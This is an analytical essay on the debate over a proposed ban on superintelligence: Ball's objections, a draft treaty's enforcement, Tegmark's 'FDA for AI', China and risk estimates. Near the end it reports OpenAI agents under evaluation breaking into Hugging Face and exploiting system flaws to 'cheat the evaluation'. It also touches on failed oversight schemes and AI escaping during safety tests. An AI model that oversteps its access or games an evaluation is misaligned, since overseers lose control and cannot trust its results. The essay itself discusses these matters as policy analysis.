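| Definition on the statement's website | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | No | Only by predicting capabilities |
| US bill, superintelligence | AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains | Arguably | Only by predicting capabilities |
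| US bill, precursor traits | AI with any one of six traits | Yes, on the sponsors' description | Only by predicting capabilities |
| British bill | AI that can seriously damage national security by subverting human authorities | Unclear | Only by predicting capabilities |
| Draft treaty | Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | It allows their use but not the training of similar models | Yes |

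Ball's argument is strongest when applied to rules that officials can enforce in advance. Of these, only the treaty does not require predicting what a model will be able to do, but it would also stop much harmless development.

### Whether researchers can show safety before building

Ball's other main objection is to the condition that scientists agree superintelligence will be safe. He argued that researchers cannot establish this by speculation and have to build "at least big parts of it" and test them in a constrained setting. Because the ban forbids building it, either nobody does the research and the ban becomes permanent, or a government authorises a special institution to do it. He considers such an institution dangerous because of the power it would hold.

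Ball summarised the condition as "until proven safe", which is stricter than the statement's wording. The statement asks for broad scientific consensus, which scientists could reach without proof, based on theory, experiments with weaker systems and an agreed level of acceptable risk. A respondent named Simeon told Ball that people can prove a technology safe before building it. Zvi thought nobody could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and that the sensible aim was to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

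Some relevant research can be done without building a superintelligence. Tegmark said his group at MIT had calculated how often people would lose control under a popular safety plan, in which humans supervise advanced AI with the help of other AI systems. In the most optimistic scenario, control failed 92% of the time. Such calculations can give people reasons not to build a system, but it is much harder to see how they alone could convince most scientists that one would be safe.

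Ball therefore has a point about the last stage of the research. Scher and colleagues partly agree with his premise, since they expect much harder safety problems to appear only in very advanced systems. But they expect that humanity could not recover from a failure at that level, so they want to prevent anyone from building such systems until researchers have solved these problems. The disagreement is about whether a laboratory could contain the system during the test. If it could, Ball's experiment is the best way to learn, but otherwise the experiment would be the accident that the statement is meant to prevent.

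Ball also conceded that he would have stayed silent if the statement had read "we shouldn't do this ever". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed it, had assumed that the condition was a compromise to make the text more acceptable to people like Ball. Zvi doubted that Ball would have kept quiet. The concession makes sense if Ball would have read "never" as a moral position, like opposition to slavery, but reads "until" as a policy that someone has to administer. As a law, though, a permanent ban would obstruct the research he wants at least as much as a conditional one.

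### Public support and threatened industries

Ball also worried about who could block new AI. He imagined the nine Supreme Court justices voting on whether GPT-7 was likely to take over the world, and expected all nine to vote no. But he thought a panel of union representatives and other interested groups would instead consider questions such as whether the model might eliminate jobs, and could reject a system that was good for society. He had told Wiblin that this was already happening, citing laws against AI mental health services.

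Tegmark agreed that the risk was real. He said the first people to sign the statement had very different reasons. Mullen, the retired admiral, saw loss of control as a threat to national security. Others feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders were concerned about human dignity.

Ball was describing a regulator, but his worry also applies to the statement's second condition, because the public can withhold its support for any reason. It applies less strongly because the condition covers only superintelligence, so therapists could not use it to stop a therapy chatbot. An industry would also find it harder to win over a whole country than to capture a panel. The risk increases if the law defines superintelligence loosely, since the public would then have a veto over ordinary products.

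A reader of Zvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever had strong public support at the start. Tegmark's argument in the debate offers a possible answer, which is that societies could let people use fire and cars first and regulate them later because they could survive the mistakes. He thinks they cannot do this with hydrogen bombs or superintelligence because they might not survive even one mistake.

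### Whether the aim can come before the plan

Several of Ball's opponents thought he expected too much detail from a single sentence. The blogger Scott Alexander defended statements of values that come without a plan. He said they create common knowledge that people care about a problem, and others can then propose specific policies. He also asked why the policy Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing. Kokotajlo called the statement "basically common sense" and acknowledged that it was not a detailed policy proposal.

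Tegmark compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters called for a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". He said in the debate that the statement was deliberately vague and was meant to create the political will for experts to work out the details. Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement, and added that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence.

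These replies answer the complaint that the statement lacks a legal definition, because campaigners don't have to write the law. But they don't show that a good definition exists. Legislators could argue about whether to set the working age at 14 or 16 while agreeing that a six-year-old should not work in a mine. With superintelligence, the clear cases are all hypothetical, and people argue about the systems that exist. The drafters of a law would therefore have to decide what counts as superintelligence, which the campaign could leave open.

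### Tegmark's "FDA for AI"

Tegmark's most substantial answer in the debate was that a law need not define superintelligence. He proposed an "FDA for AI", named after the US agency that approves medicines. A company would have to show that a potentially harmful system would not, for example, overthrow the government or teach terrorists to make biological weapons. Independent experts with no financial stake would weigh the evidence and deny approval if the company could not show that it had control of the system.

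He used the drug thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, to explain why this is better than banning a particular product. A rule against medicines that stop arms and legs from forming would not cover one that damaged the kidneys, so regulators instead make companies measure side effects of every kind. Similarly, an AI regulator would specify the unacceptable outcomes, and the company would have to show that its system avoids them.

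Ball doubted the comparison. Aviation regulators check specific things, such as whether the metal in a turbine meets a standard, and don't ask a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. He could not see what the equivalent checks would be for a system that can do almost anything, and he expected a regulator with such a broad remit to start protecting jobs. He also feared that the regulator would lock in today's assumptions. He thinks this has happened at the FDA, where large trials are badly suited to treatments designed for one patient but hard to change because an industry has been built around them.

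Tegmark pointed out that nuclear regulators do consider the overall outcome. By his account, before a company can start building a reactor, it must calculate that a meltdown is likely to happen less than once in 10,000 years. His example counters the claim that regulators only check components. But engineers understand how reactors fail well enough to make that calculation, and nobody yet has a comparable method for advanced AI.

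Ball would rather start with lawsuits over actual harm and let standards develop over a decade or more. He admitted that lawsuits are no help if everyone is dead, and that even a very large company could not pay for the damage from a pandemic. When Tegmark asked whether the standards might arrive after superintelligence, he answered, "Maybe. Yes." That is a serious weakness in his alternative, given how likely he considers superintelligence within 20 years, and it is tolerable only if the risk is as low as he believes.

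Ball's strongest reply was that Tegmark had changed the subject by arguing for an "FDA for AI", which is a licensing regime. In his closing remarks, Ball said Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself. Ball also said he would have been open to a call for companies to give guarantees based on tests of their models, depending on the details.

He is mostly right. The proposal keeps the first condition, with a panel of experts in place of a scientific consensus, but drops the requirement for public support. It also covers powerful systems that are not superintelligent, including GPT-7. Tegmark spoke mainly of approval before a launch, which leaves the same gap as OpenAI's rule about deployment.

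For superintelligence, though, requiring a licence before companies build it would at first have much the same effect as the ban. Tegmark believes no company could currently show that it would keep control, so none would get a licence. His proposal is best understood as one way to carry out half of the statement, and it resembles Amodei's plan for a federal agency.

### The criticism that the statement is too weak

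Some signatories wanted the statement to forbid more. It leaves companies free to build AGI, and these signatories doubted that anyone could reach human-level AI and reliably stop there. The owner of such a system could make it superhuman by adding hardware to run it faster or to run many copies at once. Scher and colleagues share this concern, and their treaty would halt progress before anyone built an AGI that could automate AI research, because such a system might lead very quickly to superintelligence.

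The defence of the narrower text is that it was meant to show how many people agree, and fewer would have agreed to a ban on AGI. The reaction to Sanders and Casar's bill supports this. The AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026) wrote in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that the United States certainly needed an AI agency and might need a pause of several years, but he opposed the bill because he thought a permanent ban that bound only one country went too far.

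## Objections to enforcement: concentrated power, foreign rivals and lost benefits

Even with a good legal definition of superintelligence, someone would have to detect and stop violations at home and abroad. Marcus objected to a ban that bound only the United States. Ball worries more about how governments would have to change to enforce a ban everywhere.

### Whether a ban would create a monopoly

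Ball thinks safety research on superintelligence requires building parts of it, so a ban would leave that work to whichever group had permission, which he called a "sanctioned venue and institution", according to Marketing AI Institute. In the debate Shapira hosted, he said such a group would be a monopoly, "perhaps a global governmental cartel of some kind". He answered "Basically tyranny" when asked whether he was more afraid of losing the AI race or of tyranny.

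The tyranny he has in mind resembles a medieval state. In it, a few people without democratic legitimacy control a tool of violence, a protected class lives off its legal privileges, and people in a large underclass have little control over their lives. He considers this outcome "very likely", and he thinks many kinds of regulation, including licensing, make it more likely. His objection therefore also applies to Amodei's proposed agency.

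Krishnan, who endorsed Ball's criticism, was wrong to call the statement a "Stop AI" letter, because it applies only to superintelligence. Within about a week he began asking the statement's supporters questions, some of which they welcomed as the right ones.

Zvi replied that Ball and Krishnan recognise only two options: companies build superintelligence as soon as they can, or the world creates a "global organization with essentially unchecked power". He doubted that these were the only options, and did not see why anyone who believed they were would prefer the first. Simeon, the respondent who told Ball that safety can be shown in advance, added that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power. He thought a ban could achieve the same safety with much less centralisation than Ball assumed.

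Simeon is right about simple prohibitions. For example, an international protocol forbids laser weapons designed to blind people, and it puts nobody in charge of building them. Ball's problem arises because the statement allows for lifting the ban, and someone may have to do risky research before scientists can agree that lifting it is safe.

That research need not belong to one group. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan by Kokotajlo and his co-authors for a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China. It would have "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely" towards superintelligence. The companies would disclose everything except the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders could check their work. The plan would avoid a monopoly but permit the development that the statement would forbid.

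### What the draft treaty would let governments do

Ball's fear can be tested against the detailed draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would give the main powers to two governments and a technical body they oversee.

| Who | What they would check | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council, at first the United States and China | The technical body's policy, budget and decisions | Approve challenge inspections, appoint or recall the body's head, veto its decisions |
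| Coalition Technical Body | Chip registers, training code and data, and training runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Refuse or pause a run, approve or block transfers of AI chips, change the limits for 30 days in an emergency |
| American and Chinese inspectors at the training site | Whether the code uses only methods on an approved list | Withhold written approval, without which the run cannot start |
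| National governments | Large groups of chips within their borders | Move them into declared facilities within 120 days and stop banned training |

The rules for chips would apply to any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size needs about a week to perform 10²² operations. It would need about two years for a run of 10²⁴ operations, which the draft would ban, so the draft can leave smaller clusters unmonitored. Owners would keep their chips but would have to let inspectors monitor how they used them.

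Governments would also use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to monitor researchers who have the skills to advance frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them. The draft assumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Countries would first respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work.

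While the ban lasted, nobody would have a monopoly on superintelligence, because nobody would be building it. Neither the United States nor China could loosen the limits alone. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think the present course is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would command the most powerful technology in the world. This is a good reply to Ball, because a few people also control a decisive tool in his medieval state.

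The draft confirms Ball's fear in other respects. Two governments would supervise most of the world's advanced computing, other countries would join the council only by agreement, and either founding member could keep the ban in place indefinitely by refusing to change it. The possible conditions for lifting the ban include "a globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution", which closely resembles the institution Ball described. The treaty would postpone that institution and give governments time to decide who should control it.

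### China and other developers

Three days after the statement's launch, Giulio Prisco argued in Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) that a Western ban would move the research elsewhere. He predicted that China would gain a monopoly, and that North Korea, Iran, terrorists and criminals might develop superintelligence in secret. "If ASI [artificial superintelligence] is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it", he concluded. He also pointed out that the 2023 pause letter had failed, and that investors and armed forces have strong reasons to continue.

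Prisco assumes a ban that covers only the West, although the statement does not limit it to any region. He is probably right about China if the ban is limited in that way. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also thought that a deal between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would hold for only a couple of years before someone else caught up.

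Criminals are a weaker example at present. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips, and the largest data centres are hard to hide because of their size and power consumption. But the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, training that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, too little for the draft treaty to monitor. This is the main reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research into better algorithms as well as the use of chips.

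A government could also sign the treaty and later break it. The draft leaves existing chips in place, so a country that defected could resume training quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay this by a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues judged that too difficult politically.

Prisco believes that creating superintelligent "mind children" is humanity's cosmic duty. He says he would have to oppose any ban on the research, so these arguments would not decide the matter for him.

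Ball also doubted that governments could agree on a worldwide ban, and thought it would be very damaging for the United States to slow down while others did not. But his argument did not depend on China. He said Chinese technological dominance would be bad, but it was not his nightmare.

Tegmark replied that there are two races. One is for economic and military power, which a country can win with AI tools that people control. The other, which he called a suicide race, is to be first to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party values control too much to let a company build something that might overthrow it.

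Tegmark's evidence was partly second-hand. He recalled Elon Musk telling him about a meeting in the spring of 2023 at which Musk warned senior Chinese officials that a superintelligence built in China would run the country in place of the Party. According to Tegmark, Musk said there were "a lot of long faces". Tegmark added that China introduced its first AI regulations within a month. The timing does not show that the warning caused the regulations, especially since a month is very little time to write national rules.

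The rest of the argument does not depend on Musk. China already requires companies to test models before release, largely to enforce censorship, so its government is willing to restrain AI companies. Peng Zhang of Z.ai signed the statement. Tristan Harris, another signatory, whom Zvi quotes, pointed out that Xi Jinping had personally asked for an agreement with President Biden to keep AI out of nuclear command systems.

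Even so, a government that wants control will stop a superintelligence project only if it believes that it could not control the result. Chinese leaders could expect, as American companies do, that their own engineers will keep the system under control. Tegmark's argument shows that Beijing has a motive to agree to a ban, but not that it shares his view of the danger.

Ball has since moved closer to those who want to prepare for an agreement. By July 2026 he had joined OpenAI as head of strategic futures, and Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists him among the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*. He wrote that he did not know whether slowing AI would ever be necessary, but that failing to plan for it "would be negligent". His position falls well short of supporting a ban, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that coordination is hopeless.

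### Lost benefits and the purpose of a data centre

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, made the case for the benefits in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in July 2026. He was responding to an article by Andrea Miotti that called for an international treaty against superintelligence, and he did not discuss the statement. His objections therefore apply to the statement only where it overlaps with Miotti's proposal.

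Kaplan argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than destroy it. A system that could design a deadly virus could also design a vaccine against it, and a ban might prevent both. He expects self-driving vehicles to prevent 80 to 90% of the harm from road accidents, which kill more than a million people a year. Because no test separates current systems from superintelligent ones, he thinks an effective ban would have to stop all related research and withdraw today's frontier models.

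Self-driving cars are a poor example to use against the statement, because a car that drives better than people is not superintelligent. Tegmark named them in the debate as a tool he wants to keep, along with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Even the draft treaty would allow exceptions for self-driving vehicles and medical technology. It would also leave existing general models in use, though scientists who rely on them would do without much better ones.

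The vaccine example is harder to answer. Tegmark would rather have a safe superintelligence in 20 years than an unsafe one in three, and would use controllable tools until then. If only superintelligence could cure some diseases, people would keep dying of them during those years. Scher and colleagues reply that defence may not keep up with attack. Some weapons are much cheaper to use than to stop, and attackers may have the technology first even where defenders eventually win.

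Prisco and Kaplan both propose good AI as the protection against bad AI. For superintelligence, that depends on someone being able to build a good one, which scientists would have to establish to meet the statement's first condition.

Kaplan also attacks Miotti's suggestion that governments could enforce a treaty by using satellites and other intelligence to look for large data centres. He objects that a data centre might be mining bitcoin, streaming films or processing Amazon orders, and compares the idea to assuming that every speedboat off South America is carrying drugs.

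Kaplan is right that a photograph of a building does not show what its computers are doing. The draft treaty would use satellites and power consumption to find the sites, then send inspectors inside. Governments would register the chips and try to keep them apart from ordinary computers, and inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or running old ones. Chips that securely report their own use might eventually replace some visits, but Scher and colleagues think good versions are two to five years away. Kaplan's objection means that verification has to be intrusive, not that it is impossible, and this intrusiveness strengthens Ball's complaint about concentrated power.

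### How likely the disaster is

Whether enforcement is worth these drawbacks depends largely on how great the danger is. Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people at 0.01%, which Shapira misquoted during the debate as 0.1%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control of AI at over 90%. People could lose control without dying in large numbers, so the two men were estimating slightly different things, but this explains little of the roughly 9,000-fold gap.

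Ball thinks people who imagine future risks tend to exaggerate them because they assume society will stay the same. He said that someone shown today's AI tools five years earlier would have predicted the end of elections and of software engineering jobs. He also noted that people have always used technology to improve technology, such as using iron to make better iron, without setting off a runaway process. Tegmark answered that humans had always been part of those loops and had set their pace. A machine that could do all the research itself would remove that limit. Ball's examples are good evidence about tools that people can adapt to, but much weaker evidence about a system that improves faster than people can respond.

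Tegmark supported his estimate with the 92% failure rate his group calculated for one safety plan. The figure comes from his spoken summary of a paper he wrote with three MIT graduate students. A different plan might work better, and he invited anyone who had one to publish it. The result is a reason to distrust that plan, but it can't establish a 90% risk across all the ways companies might build superintelligence.

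The computer scientist Pedro Domingos mocked the statement by calling for a ban on supercolliders until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that they won't create a black hole that swallows the universe. The joke works only if superintelligence is about as unlikely to cause a catastrophe as a particle accelerator. If scientists thought there was a substantial chance of a black hole, his two conditions would be sensible.

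### Whether companies would hold back a dangerous model

Ball's estimate is low partly because he trusts the companies. He said that if a model seemed likely to overthrow the American government, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Google would probably call the government rather than release it. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide would not have sold it either if they had known what it did. He added that Amodei and Altman had both acknowledged substantial risks of disaster and were continuing anyway.

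The companies have since shown some restraint, which slightly supports Ball's trust. Altman said that OpenAI had paused its own training, and Anthropic later delayed training its next model. But OpenAI acted only after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

The break-in also shows that Ball's prediction leaves out harm done before release. The OpenAI agents that carried it out were still under evaluation, so no decision about release could have prevented it.

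Kaplan, writing the day after the news broke, saw the incident as evidence against the fear of runaway AI. His reasons, given in Persuasion, were that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards and told the model to pursue advanced attacks, and that the model then completed its task and reported the results. He may be right that it had no wish for freedom. But by his own account it also used flaws in both companies' systems to "cheat the evaluation", so it was not simply following instructions. Hacking also does a company the same harm if the agents were only trying to get a good score.

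The statement would not have stopped the break-in either, because the agents were well short of superintelligence. But Ball's prediction covers only the moment of release, and a much more capable system could escape in the same way during a test of whether it was safe to release.
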